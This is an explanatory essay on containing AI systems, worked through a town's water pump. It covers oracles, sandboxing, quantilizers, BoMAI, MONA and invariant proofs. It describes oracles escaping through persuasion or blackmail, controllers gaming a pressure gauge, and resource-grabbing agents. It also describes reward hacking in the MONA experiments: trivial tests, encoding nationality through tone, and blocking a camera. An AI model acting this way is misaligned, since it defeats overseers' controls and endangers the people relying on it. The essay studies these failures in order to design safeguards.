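A practical compromise would be to have the system fill in a form, choosing only from, for example, a catalogue of 64 pumps, eight classes of pipe and eight maximum speeds. That allows 4,096 combinations, or 12 bits. A simulation that takes a minute per combination could test them all for safety in under three days. Engineers could then remove the unsafe ones, and the system could still help by weighing cost, wear and the town's likely growth. The town would have to give up any design that isn't in the catalogue.

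The literature calls an AI system limited in this way a low-bandwidth oracle. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) analysed it under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, earns its highest possible reward by escaping, and has at least one possible output that would lead to its release. They defend against this by letting it choose only from a list that contains no such output. For more general answers, they suggest estimating *K*, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and allowing only shorter messages. *K* is hard to estimate because it depends on who reads the message and what they can do.

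Answers that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, people trust messages of at most 5 bits, but the question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. Splitting the answer between two oracles keeps each message within the limit, but people will have vetted only the 32 possible first halves and the 32 possible second halves, not the 1,024 pairs. The oracles could therefore each supply half of a dangerous message. A combination can be dangerous even without collusion. In the pump example, if one answer selects the pipe and another selects the pump, each may be safe with some partner, but the strongest pump will still burst the weakest pipe.

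Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore check each answer, reward the oracle and end its run before asking for the next answer. The reward must also depend only on the current answer, so that an oracle gains nothing by spreading a message over several. This suits questions that break into parts people can check separately, but not the pump's control stage. A choice between speeding up, slowing down and stopping carries only about 1.6 bits, but one such command a second makes 3^86,400 possible sequences in a day. Some of those sequences could set up pressure surges that no single command would cause. To guard against these surges, the town needs the governor and a proof that covers every sequence of commands.

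Even a short answer from a vetted list can be a bad guide if it changes the facts it describes. If an oracle names the share that will rise most and investors rush to buy it, the oracle has helped cause the rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the incentive to influence events in this way. A machine occasionally, at random, hides the answer from everyone and scores it against what later happens. The oracle is rewarded only on those occasions, so it gains nothing by influencing readers, and its answers can be of any length.

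In their experiment, a small neural network trained in this way learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the predictions. Publishing the predictions raised the companies' profits, and the network's errors persisted in those cases because it was predicting what would have happened if nobody had read them. Such an oracle could forecast the town's demand for water tomorrow, but it would be a poor way to design the pump, because the town would sometimes have to build and test a pump from a report that nobody had read.

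### How small outputs grow

*K* is hard to estimate because the surroundings can amplify an output of any size. The simplest amplifier is stored energy. Suppose the town keeps a day's water in a tank 50 metres up. The water stores the 410 kilowatt-hours needed to lift it, and a one-bit command to open the drain valve releases it all. But the tank can empty only once, and an engineer can use its height and volume to calculate the most energy it can release.

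Software that copies itself has no such store to run down. On January 25, 2003, a worm, which is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, began to spread among computers running Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the worm, known as Slammer or Sapphire, was only 376 bytes long, so a single 404-byte network packet could carry it. Each infected computer sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed.

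In the first minute, the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the computers it could infect, and it eventually infected at least 75,000. After about three minutes, the infected machines were sending more than 55 million packets, or about 22 gigabytes, a second. Growth then slowed because the worm's traffic clogged the networks. So for a computer with this flaw, *K* was at most 376 bytes.

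Slammer's traffic led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines, even though the worm contained no instructions to damage anything. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm also disabled data-entry terminals at the emergency telephone service in Bellevue, Washington. Many sites began blocking the worm's packets within an hour. This relieved the networks but didn't limit the spread, because the worm had already infected nearly every vulnerable machine.

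Limiting only the first machine to send the worm would have achieved little. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 copies of the worm a second. A machine limited to 10 kilobytes a second could have sent about 25, and would have taken roughly half an hour to infect its first victim. The worm would then have spread at full speed through machines that had no limit.

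People can also amplify a system's outputs. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that a skilled oracle might get itself released by pretending to be benevolent, or through bribery or blackmail. They mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another to let it out, and these attempts succeeded surprisingly often. Games between people are weak evidence about any AI system, but they suggest that we shouldn't rely on a reader's resolve to keep an oracle contained.

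A reader can also extend the system's reach without being persuaded to do anything drastic. If an engineer copies a program from the report's appendix onto an office computer, the system's reach includes the office network. A megabyte can hold about 2,600 programs the size of the Slammer worm.

### When a limit on outputs limits the outcome

Like a resource bound, an output bound limits the outcome only with a further premise, in this case a known limit on the effect any permitted output can have in its surroundings. If the output is *b* bits long and any permitted output can cause at most *M* harm per bit in those surroundings, the total harm is at most *Mb*, but the difficulty is in knowing *M*.

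In a sealed test cell, people can know enough about the surroundings to bound the harm an AI system could do. Suppose the engineers first let the system control a pump in a locked steel room, on a closed loop of pipe that holds two cubic metres of water. A fuse limits the motor to three kilowatts, a timer cuts the power after an hour, nobody is inside, and no data line leaves the room. Whatever commands the system sends, the worst result is three kilowatt-hours of misdirected energy, two tonnes of water on the floor and a ruined pump. The engineers can work this out from the fuse, the timer and the volume of water. They don't need to limit *b*, because the contents of the room cap the harm however many commands the system sends. This applies the chemical engineers' principle of keeping a small inventory, except that here the inventory belongs to the system's surroundings.

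The upper limit holds only while the room stays sealed. If the engineers copy the tested controller into the real waterworks, its commands will affect different surroundings, which have a different *M*.

Nobody knows *M* for an open society. An estimate would have to cover every unpatched computer, every reader a message might persuade and every full tank whose valve can be controlled over a network. The number of computers running the vulnerable software limited how far Slammer could spread, but nobody had counted them in advance, and even afterwards Moore and colleagues could give only a minimum. Microsoft had released a patch in 2002, months before the outbreak, but enough computers remained unpatched for Slammer to disrupt airlines. *M* can also rise suddenly when someone discovers a new flaw in common software, even if the AI system and its limits stay the same.

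The town can still cap some individual hazards by changing the surroundings. Buying the weaker pump, for example, would limit steady pressure. But that pump wouldn't help if the report persuaded the town to stop testing its water for bacteria.

### Limits on materials

A cap on materials works the same way. Suppose the town later lets the AI system add chlorine to the water, at a normal dose of one milligram per litre. The town uses three million litres a day, so a day's supply is three kilograms. If the dosing tank never holds more than this, no command can add more than three kilograms before someone refills it. But the cap doesn't limit the concentration. If the whole tank emptied into one hour's flow of 125,000 litres, the dose would be 24 times the normal one. The town would also have to restrict the dosing rate, for example with an outlet too narrow to empty the tank in less than a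 day.

Capping a harmful substance helps when the harm requires a certain amount of it and the system can't get more from its surroundings. Some materials can cause harm in tiny amounts. A key that opens the pump house weighs only a few grams. In other cases, the system can get more than the cap allows from its surroundings. If it can order through the town's purchasing office, or persuade someone who reads its output to do so, it can get whatever the town's money can buy. A materials cap is therefore only as effective as the limits on the system's access to networks and people.

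Capping the starting stock is least effective against things that copy themselves. If a stock *N*₀ doubles every *d* days, it reaches *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* days, so dividing the starting stock by *k* only delays the growth by *d* log₂ *k* days. If a water weed in the town's reservoir doubles every two days, starting with a gram instead of a kilogram delays it by about 20 days. At the Slammer worm's early growth rate, starting with one infected computer instead of a thousand delays the spread by about 85 seconds. The final amount is much the same either way, because it depends on the area of the reservoir or the number of vulnerable machines. The same arithmetic would apply to any factory that could build a second factory from ordinary materials.

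A useful cap on something that replicates must limit an ingredient that it needs and that its surroundings lack. For instance, the weed's growth is limited by the phosphate in the water, so keeping phosphate out of the reservoir limits the weed no matter how much was there at the start. Keeping the weed out would also work, but a single missed fragment could start the growth again.

### Circuits that used unplanned channels

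Every limit on a system's reach depends on a list of channels, and some older electronics experiments show that such a list can be incomplete even when nothing is trying to evade it. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a genetic algorithm to configure 100 cells of a programmable chip. A genetic algorithm repeatedly keeps the best designs in a population and makes new ones by mixing and randomly altering them. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one, without a clock or any components outside the chip. Thompson tested every candidate on the real chip instead of in a simulation. The run took two to three weeks, and by about the 4,100th generation the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

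Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. The working part of the circuit consisted of 32 cells, some of which had no connected path to the output. Holding one of these constant severely degraded the circuit, even though its logic output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears as a connection on a circuit diagram.

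*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that Layzell evolved from ten transistors to oscillate at 25 kilohertz. Half of the 20 runs succeeded, but some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, apparently by using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. The researchers also simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real ones, but the simulated circuits didn't oscillate. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to zero volts.

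These results are easy to overstate. Thompson's algorithm made about 250,000 tests on physical hardware, whereas an AI system that runs as ordinary software can't rearrange the transistors beneath it. The evolved radio only received signals. The circuits were also fragile, and Thompson's lost about 7% of its score when he moved it to another part of the same chip. Still, the experiments show that an optimising process can come to rely on physical effects that its designers left out of their model, a problem that also affects systems with formal proofs of security.

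### Training without the live internet

AI companies now apply some of these limits to their most advanced systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides the work into research, use by staff and release to outside users. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its frontier systems without an internet connection, a restriction it imposed after a research system briefly gained limited access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three layers of separation: a sandbox restricts what each system may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and an outer boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

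*OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the systems now use a stored version of the web. Reading a live website also sends information out, because every request goes to an outside computer. A choice among a million pages transmits about 20 bits to anyone who can see the request, and a search query can carry whole sentences. With a copy inside the boundary, the system can read without sending anything out, although the pages will be out of date.

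OpenAI also prepares for the isolation to fail. It has teams of its strongest systems look for ways out, monitors all output from its frontier systems, and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a system has reached the internet. A central control can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞 attributes the delay to cached permission checks, and OpenAI is working to reduce it to zero. The control acts on the infrastructure that runs the systems, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function.

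Thirty-five seconds is quick for a large organisation, though at its early rate Slammer would have multiplied about 17-fold in that time. OpenAI's list of channels also had gaps. In October 2026 the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system, KSL reported.

The isolation ends before the public gets access. Once a system has passed a safety review, OpenAI's staff use it outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk. From then on, the company relies more on monitoring and on alignment, which means getting a system to behave as its developers intend. The trained system is thus the largest output of the isolated stage, and it leaves the sandbox with the company's approval, retaining whatever it learned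 there.

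## Systems that gain from exceeding their limits

The Slammer worm and Thompson's circuits got past people's limits, though doing so served no goal of theirs. An AI system pursuing a goal may do better at it by exceeding a limit, and a capable system may find ways to do so that no engineer has thought of. How much it could gain depends on the goal.

Let *V*(*r*) be the best score a system can reach on its goal with resources *r*. Under a cap *R* it reaches *V*(*R*), and another *d* units would add *V*(*R* + *d*) − *V*(*R*). Suppose the town asks for the most efficient pump possible. The system can always simulate another impeller shape, so extra units are worth something however high the cap is. This goal is open-ended, meaning that more resources can always serve it better. Suppose instead that the town asks for a pump that lifts its three million litres a day by 50 metres on at most 600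 kilowatt-hours. Once the system has verified that a design does this, more computing adds nothing, and a cap above that point doesn't reduce its score.

With an open-ended goal, a thorough search for better pumps is also a search for ways around the cap, because the 100 kilowatt-hour limit and friction in the bearings both lower the score, and removing either would raise it. Running simulations on an office computer, starting a second program that the meter doesn't cover, or persuading an engineer to allow another day would improve the design, and a system could do any of these without hostility to the town.

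A goal can sound narrow and still be open-ended. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, recalls an example that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave around 1990. Playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow goal, but turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery would serve it.

### A model of resource gathering

Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable systems would try to gather resources, whatever their final goals. Bostrom later called the general idea instrumental convergence. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the idea into theorems.

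The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and an action may use up resources or yield new ones. The agent's score is a sum over the final states of the regions, *U*(*s*) = Σ *Uᵢ*(*sᵢ*), and it carries out whichever feasible plan gives the highest total. Resources are not counted in this sum, so the agent does not value them for their own sake.

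Suppose the state of a region makes no difference to the score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the region offers a "cheap lunch" if some series of actions there gives back everything it uses and yields something extra, as solar panels can produce more energy than it took to make them. Let *u* be the best total the agent can reach elsewhere without taking anything from this region. If the proceeds of the cheap lunch are enough to carry out a plan elsewhere that scores more than *u*, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. This is because a plan that takes nothing from the region scores at most *u* elsewhere, and the region itself adds the same amount either way, so the plan with the extra resources scores higher.

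This holds even if the agent's score depends slightly on the region's state. If the region's best and worst states differ by Δ in that score, the agent still takes resources from the region whenever those resources would let the agent score more than *u* + Δ elsewhere.

In the paper's toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Its score is the number of ones, weighted by region. Suppose the pump design is a row of four zeros with weight 1, and the hospital's computers are a row of four ones with weight *w*. If the agent spares the hospital, it must burn two of the design's bits to flip the other two, for a score of 2 + 4*w*. If it burns the hospital's bits instead, it can flip all four of the design's, for a score of 4. It therefore burns the hospital's bits whenever *w* is below 0.5.

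In this model, starting with few resources does not weaken the agent's incentive to get more. A cap helps only if it makes it impossible for the agent to take the actions that would gain it more resources. The cap must then be enough on its own, because nothing in the agent's goal gives the agent a reason to stay within it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the mathematics is easy, so the argument depends on its assumptions. The agent knows what every action will do and always finds the best plan. No real system can do this, and they accept that the model describes what a system would do if it could work out how, not what a particular program will find. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes shutting it down awkward to represent. The model also leaves out chance. A real system that raided the hospital's computers might get caught and lose everything, and if the expected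 loss is greater than the value of the computers, leaving them alone is the better plan. Under the model, an agent will likewise trade with people as long as trading yields more than taking.

The theorem also doesn't apply when the agent can already reach its highest possible score with what it has, because then no plan scores more than *u*. But a weaker theorem in the paper still holds. If the agent is indifferent to a region and loses nothing by taking resources from it, at least one optimal plan takes them. Such an agent would score the same whether or not it took the hospital's computers.

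### When a system looks for errors in the model

Omohundro wanted engineers to prove limits on a system's hardware and resources, but he also warned against imposing such limits on a system that gains from breaking them. The proof applies to a model of the machine, and a system motivated to break the limit would look for states that the model describes incorrectly. He cited a result from cryptography in which researchers showed that one virtual machine, a simulated computer supposedly isolated from others on the same hardware, could extract a decryption key from another by monitoring the processor's instruction cache.

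Suppose the model behind the governor's proof is wrong about one state of the waterworks in a billion. A controller that sends one command a second and visits states at random would reach such a state about once in 32 years. A controller that gains from exceeding six bar could seek one out. For example, if the gauge reports the average pressure over each second, the controller could swing the pressure between four and seven bar several times a second, and the gauge would read about five and a half. Years of safe running under the first controller would therefore be poor evidence that the second is safe. Omohundro makes the same point about random hardware faults, since a system can push its hardware out of the conditions in which engineers measured the fault rate.

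He proposes both choosing the system's goals so that it "wants" to obey the constraint and proving from outside that the constraint holds. A system that "wants" to obey may still fail to find actions that do. It also applies its own definition of the constraint. If the controller defines "pressure" as the reading on the gauge, it can keep that reading low while the main bursts. A proof uses the engineers' definition, but it inherits the errors in their model.

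This requires designers to have some control over the system's goals, which the limits were supposed to make unnecessary. If they could reliably give a system whatever goals they chose, they would have much less need for limits. But Omohundro doesn't require the system to share human values, only that it gain nothing by breaking the constraint.

### Services with a deadline and a budget

Drexler argues that designers can largely remove an AI system's incentive to exceed its limits by building it as a service. Practical tasks such as translating a book or improving a design are nearly always limited in scope and duration, or designers can make them so, and they have to finish at an acceptable cost. Drexler accepts Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, and points out that this includes small goals. Self-preservation and extra resources help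 a system only if its goal reaches far enough into the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and making it more intelligent wouldn't extend that goal.

His other argument concerns optimisation, which many writers on AI risk treat as the source of the danger. If developers penalise a system for the computing it uses and for effects outside its task, he argues, stronger optimisation removes whatever the task doesn't need, so the optimised parts would have no spare time to think about world domination.

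Services can include agents. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler gave self-driving cars as an example, since they plan and act within bounded time and resources. For decisions with large effects, he would have the system offer people several options and leave the choice to them. His report also describes how the approach could fail. A system trained to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts, with unrestricted access to the internet, might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid.

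Drexler is probably right that most useful tasks can have an end, but the penalty for using resources covers only what the developers measure. A system penalized for electricity on its own meter, but not for time on the office computers, gains by moving its work to those computers. Some jobs are also hard to divide into short tasks. A town needs water indefinitely. It could give the controller a new task every morning, to keep the pressure between three and six bar until midnight, but a controller whose task covers only that day may leave the storage tank empty. The town would have to make the midnight water level part of the task, along with anything else that the next day depends on.

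### From 99% to 99.99%

Extra resources are still useful when a task has an end. Suppose the system scores 1 if the town has a working design by midnight and 0 if it doesn't. After using its 100 kilowatt-hours, it estimates a 99% chance of success, and another 50 would raise that to 99.99%. Nothing else affects the score, so a system that maximises its expected score takes the extra energy. It has the same reason to guard against power cuts and against any engineer who might stop it early. *V*(*r*) can't exceed 1, but it keeps rising with *r* because the system can never be certain of success.

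One reply is to subtract a penalty for resource use from the system's score, as Drexler suggests. Suppose every further 25 kilowatt-hours cuts the risk of failure tenfold, and each kilowatt-hour carries a penalty of 0.001 points. Using the extra 50 would then lose the system 0.05 points and gain it 0.0099, so it would do best to stop just short of 100, even without a switch to force it. This works for energy, but because of amplification, some of the most harmful ways to improve the odds take almost no energy, such as sending a message that talks an engineer out of stopping the run. The developers would have to penalize the effects of such a message as well, which requires a measure of side effects that the system can't get around.

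Another reply goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who proposed in 1956 that an agent could "satisfice", or accept any plan that is good enough. A system that settles for 99% doesn't need the extra energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this is safe, because the rule doesn't determine which of the good-enough plans the system will choose. A plan to build a second, more powerful system to make sure the job gets done would also be good enough.

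### Quantilizers

A quantilizer narrows that choice by staying close to what people ordinarily do. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of what it should avoid: a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

Let *D* be the distribution of designs that competent engineers would ordinarily produce for the pump. A *q*-quantilizer, as defined in *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019), ranks these designs by expected score and returns one at random from the best fraction *q*. With *q* = 1 it imitates the engineers, and as *q* shrinks it behaves more like a maximiser.

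Let *c*(*a*) be the harm from design *a* that the score leaves out, which is never less than zero. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction *q* and scales up the probabilities of the rest to fill the gap, so it chooses any given design with probability *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*. Multiplying by *c*(*a*) and adding over all designs gives

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

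The expected harm is thus at most 1/*q* times what ordinary designs would cause. The method's main attraction is that designers don't need to know what *c* measures, since they can't list every harm in advance.

With *q* = 0.01, the factor is 100. If one ordinary design in 100,000 would burst the main and do a million euros of damage, the expected damage is €10 for an ordinary design and at most €1,000 for the quantilizer's. The same bound applies to resource gathering. If one engineer in a billion would respond to the town's request by taking over the hospital's computers, the chance that the quantilizer does so is at most one in ten million.

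If one ordinary design in 100 would burst the main, however, the bound allows a probability of 100 × 0.01 = 1, so it gives no protection. This worst case could happen because pumps matched to an overrated pipe may look cheapest on paper, so the flawed 1% of designs could be exactly the top 1%. The bound gives no protection against any disaster whose ordinary probability is *q* or more. For very severe disasters, it stops being useful at lower probabilities, because a one-in-a-million chance of poisoning the town could become one in 10,000.

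Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If the controller quantilizes each command separately, each choice can make a harmful sequence up to 100 times more likely. Two commands can therefore make it up to 10,000 times more likely, and ten can eliminate any practical safety margin. Quantilizing over whole days of commands would keep the factor at 100, but the town would need a distribution of ordinary days to draw from.

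The bound also limits how good the results can be. If only one ordinary design in a million is excellent, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks such a design about once in 10,000 tries. To pick one every time, *q* must be one in a million, which raises the bound on hidden harm to a factor of a million. Similarly, if the thousand drafts that the town's system could write within its energy allowance resemble ordinary designs, keeping the best one multiplies the expected hidden harm by at most 1,000.

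Carey defends the method by arguing that people may forget to include some failures in a score but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If so, the harms missing from the score are rare in *D*, and the bound is useful for such rare harms. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### An agent with nothing to gain outside its room

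Another way to answer the objection is to limit what outside events can add to a system's score. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The operator reads its text on a screen, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, with zero reward for any remaining steps. By the time BoMAI's text can affect anything outside the room, its rewards for the episode are already fixed, so computers or money outside can't improve its score.

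Cohen and colleagues show that this reasoning has a gap. BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise, and it may learn this incorrectly. It considers many possible world-models, updates their probabilities as evidence comes in, and plans each episode with the most probable one. The reward might be the number the operator types in one model and the number stored in a certain memory cell in another. The two models predict the same rewards as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But under the memory-cell model, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside that later alters the cell.

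To rule out such models, BoMAI starts with a bias against models that need a lot of memory to simulate an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's initial weight by *β*, a number between 0 and 1. A model in which outside events can affect the current rewards has to track both the room and the outside world during the episode. It therefore needs more memory than a model without that influence, which can leave the outside world frozen until the episode is over.

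Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events caused by the same episode's actions. Their theorem states that the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1 as *β* approaches zero. From then on, it has no use for power outside the room. Another theorem states that its rewards eventually match or exceed those of a human mentor, who takes over for some episodes, but less and less often.

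The results rest on strong assumptions. The true description of the world must be among the models that BoMAI considers, which in effect requires it to simulate the whole world and many alternatives, so nobody could run it. Every accurate model that isn't benign must also use more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues give an intuitive argument for this and some loose evidence from a public leaderboard of game-like tasks, where the better programs for larger environments used more memory. The theorem also requires that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the room lets no information out while the door is shut. The room's proposed design blocks all the known ways for information to travel, but there may be others, since Thompson's circuits used paths that weren't on any diagram.

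The theorem doesn't specify the episode after which BoMAI is safe. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early on that opening the door stops the rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to plan anything elaborate there. Their argument is plausible, but they present it as informal.

Even a perfectly unambitious BoMAI could design a bad pump for the town. It earns its reward when the operator approves the report, before anyone has built anything, so it benefits from a convincing design and only indirectly from a correct one. Cohen and colleagues concede this but don't count it as dangerous, because people can learn from a faulty answer and then have the system criticise the next proposal. This is reasonable when the faulty answer is a weak argument in a research paper, but less so when it is a wrong pressure rating for a water main. The arrangement doesn't suit the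 control stage at all, because the pump is outside the room.

### Training on short horizons

Although nobody can build BoMAI, developers can train real systems on short horizons. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a way to do this at Google DeepMind. Their method targets reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. Researchers have seen this in many trained systems, including agents built on language models. Some hacks take several steps, in which a harmless-looking early action sets up a later payoff. For example, a pump controller might learn to run the motor so that the gauge drifts low, and then collect extra reward for weeks by pumping harder than the rules allow.

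Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. In state *sᵢ*, it favours the action *aᵢ* that maximises *r*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) plus the expected sum of all later rewards. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops the later rewards and maximises

*rᴵ*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + *rᴬ*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*),

where *rᴵ* is the immediate reward and *rᴬ* is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The system can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer beforehand. If nobody can see why making the gauge drift would be a good idea, the controller earns nothing for doing it.

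Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent gains from controlling every later state and reward, while a MONA agent gains only from controlling its current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent may therefore still benefit from misleading the overseer about its current action, but it has no incentive to prepare a deception for later.

They compared the methods in three small environments, giving both the same feedback in each.

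In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the system learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on good tests the researchers had held back. The MONA system earned less reward but did better on the held-back tests.

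The second environment involved loan applications. The system first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary system learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor rarely objected. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary system's performance fell sharply. The MONA system scored about as well as a system could without using nationality, and the swap did not affect it.

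The third was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. Agents with longer horizons learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both into the hole, scoring twice. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single block, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with very noisy forecasts, at least one horizon gave good results without the hack.

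These results are strong, but the cases are small and artificial. The two language-model environments have only two steps, and the researchers had to prompt the coding system to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The protection is also easy to lose. In a further experiment on the loan task, the hidden signals returned when the approval came from letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job and scoring its decision. The approval has to be based on what the overseer expects of an action, never on its observed results.

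Farquhar and colleagues say that a system trained with MONA would struggle to learn a move such as AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think better monitoring is enough for those. MONA also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a system might pursue a hack for reasons that this training didn't create.

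It also doesn't prevent harm within a single step. In the coding task, a system could still have copied the expected answers into its program. So developers have to keep each step smaller than the smallest one that could do unacceptable damage. At the design stage, approving the whole megabyte report at once would be too large a step, and the town would do better to approve the pipe, the pump and the maximum speed separately. At the control stage, a single command to stop the motor can send a surge through the main before anyone has judged it.

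## How a proof that an action is impossible works

A governor between the AI system and the pump's motor can reduce an excessive command before it reaches the motor, whether or not the system benefits from sending it. How far the town can rely on the governor depends on what engineers can prove about it. A useful first proof takes only a few lines.

### A proof for the pump

Let *pₜ* be the pressure in the main, in bar, at second *t*. The AI system may ask the motor to raise the pressure by any amount *uₜ*, from zero upwards. Meanwhile the town draws water, which lowers the pressure by some amount *dₜ*, also zero or more. The governor passes on a rise of

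*vₜ* = min(*uₜ*, 6 − *pₜ*),

so at 5.5 bar it turns a request for two more bar into a request for half a bar. One second later the pressure is

*pₜ₊₁* = *pₜ* + *vₜ* − *dₜ*.

The specification requires *pₜ* ≤ 6 at every second. The proof is by induction, which means showing that the limit holds at the start and that every step preserves it. The town switches the pump on at four bar, so the limit holds at the start. Now suppose it holds at second *t*. Then 6 − *pₜ* is not negative, so the motor can carry out the governor's command. (The motor can add pressure or add none, but it can't draw water back out of the main.) Since *vₜ* is at most 6 − *pₜ*, the next pressure is at most *pₜ* + (6 − *pₜ*) − *dₜ*, which is 6 − *dₜ*, and so at most 6. The limit therefore also holds a second later, and by the same reasoning at every second after that.

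The AI system appears in this proof only as *uₜ*, which can be arbitrarily large. A system skilled at sabotage is therefore no more likely to break the limit than one that chooses *uₜ* at random.

The specification is still met if the system always requests zero, so the theorem also holds for a pump that never runs and leaves the taps dry. To guarantee a minimum pressure, the engineers would need another theorem, which would be harder to prove because it would have to include an assumption about how much water people draw.

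Everything else in the argument is an assumption about the waterworks. For example, the argument assumes that the governor uses the true pressure *pₜ*, but the governor has only a gauge reading. If the gauge can read up to 0.2 bar too low, the pressure can reach 6.2. The engineers can fix this by clipping at a gauge reading of 5.8. The governor then allows a rise only when the gauge reads below 5.8, and that rise takes the true pressure to 6 at most. When the gauge reads 5.8 or more, the pressure stays at or below its previous value. As a result, the town sometimes gets less pressure than the pipe could bear.

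Other assumptions are easier to miss. The model uses a single pressure for the whole main, but water pressure rises by about one bar for every ten metres downhill. If the gauge stands 15 metres above the lowest stretch of pipe, six bar at the gauge means about seven and a half at the bottom. The model also assumes that only the motor can raise the pressure, which is false if someone connects a second pump to the same main. It leaves out anything that happens between one second and the next. It also assumes that the chip computes the minimum correctly, that no other wire leads to the motor, and that the pipe can withstand six bar.

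*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) judges formal evidence by whether the proofs are sound, whether the tools are qualified for the job, and whether the verified model matches the system as built. With a proof as short as this one, almost all the doubt is about whether the model matches the system.

### Finding an invariant

An invariant is a property that every step preserves. The property engineers care about is often true but not itself an invariant, so they have to find a stronger property that is.

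Suppose the pump has momentum. The pressure rises by *s* bar each second, where *s* is a multiple of 0.1, and the governor can lower *s* by only 0.1 per second. At 5.9 bar with *s* = 0.5, the limit still holds, but the pressure will pass six whatever the governor does next. It should have started braking earlier. Under full braking from *s*, the pressure still rises by *s* + (*s* − 0.1) + … + 0.1, which adds up to *s*(*s* + 0.1)/0.2. For *s* = 0.5 that is 1.5 bar. The engineers therefore prove that

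*p* + *s*(*s* + 0.1)/0.2 ≤ 6

at every second. Full braking keeps the left-hand side constant, because the pressure gains exactly what the remaining rise loses. The governor can thus always preserve the inequality by braking, and it can allow any other command that keeps the total at six or less. The second term is never negative, so the pressure never exceeds six either.

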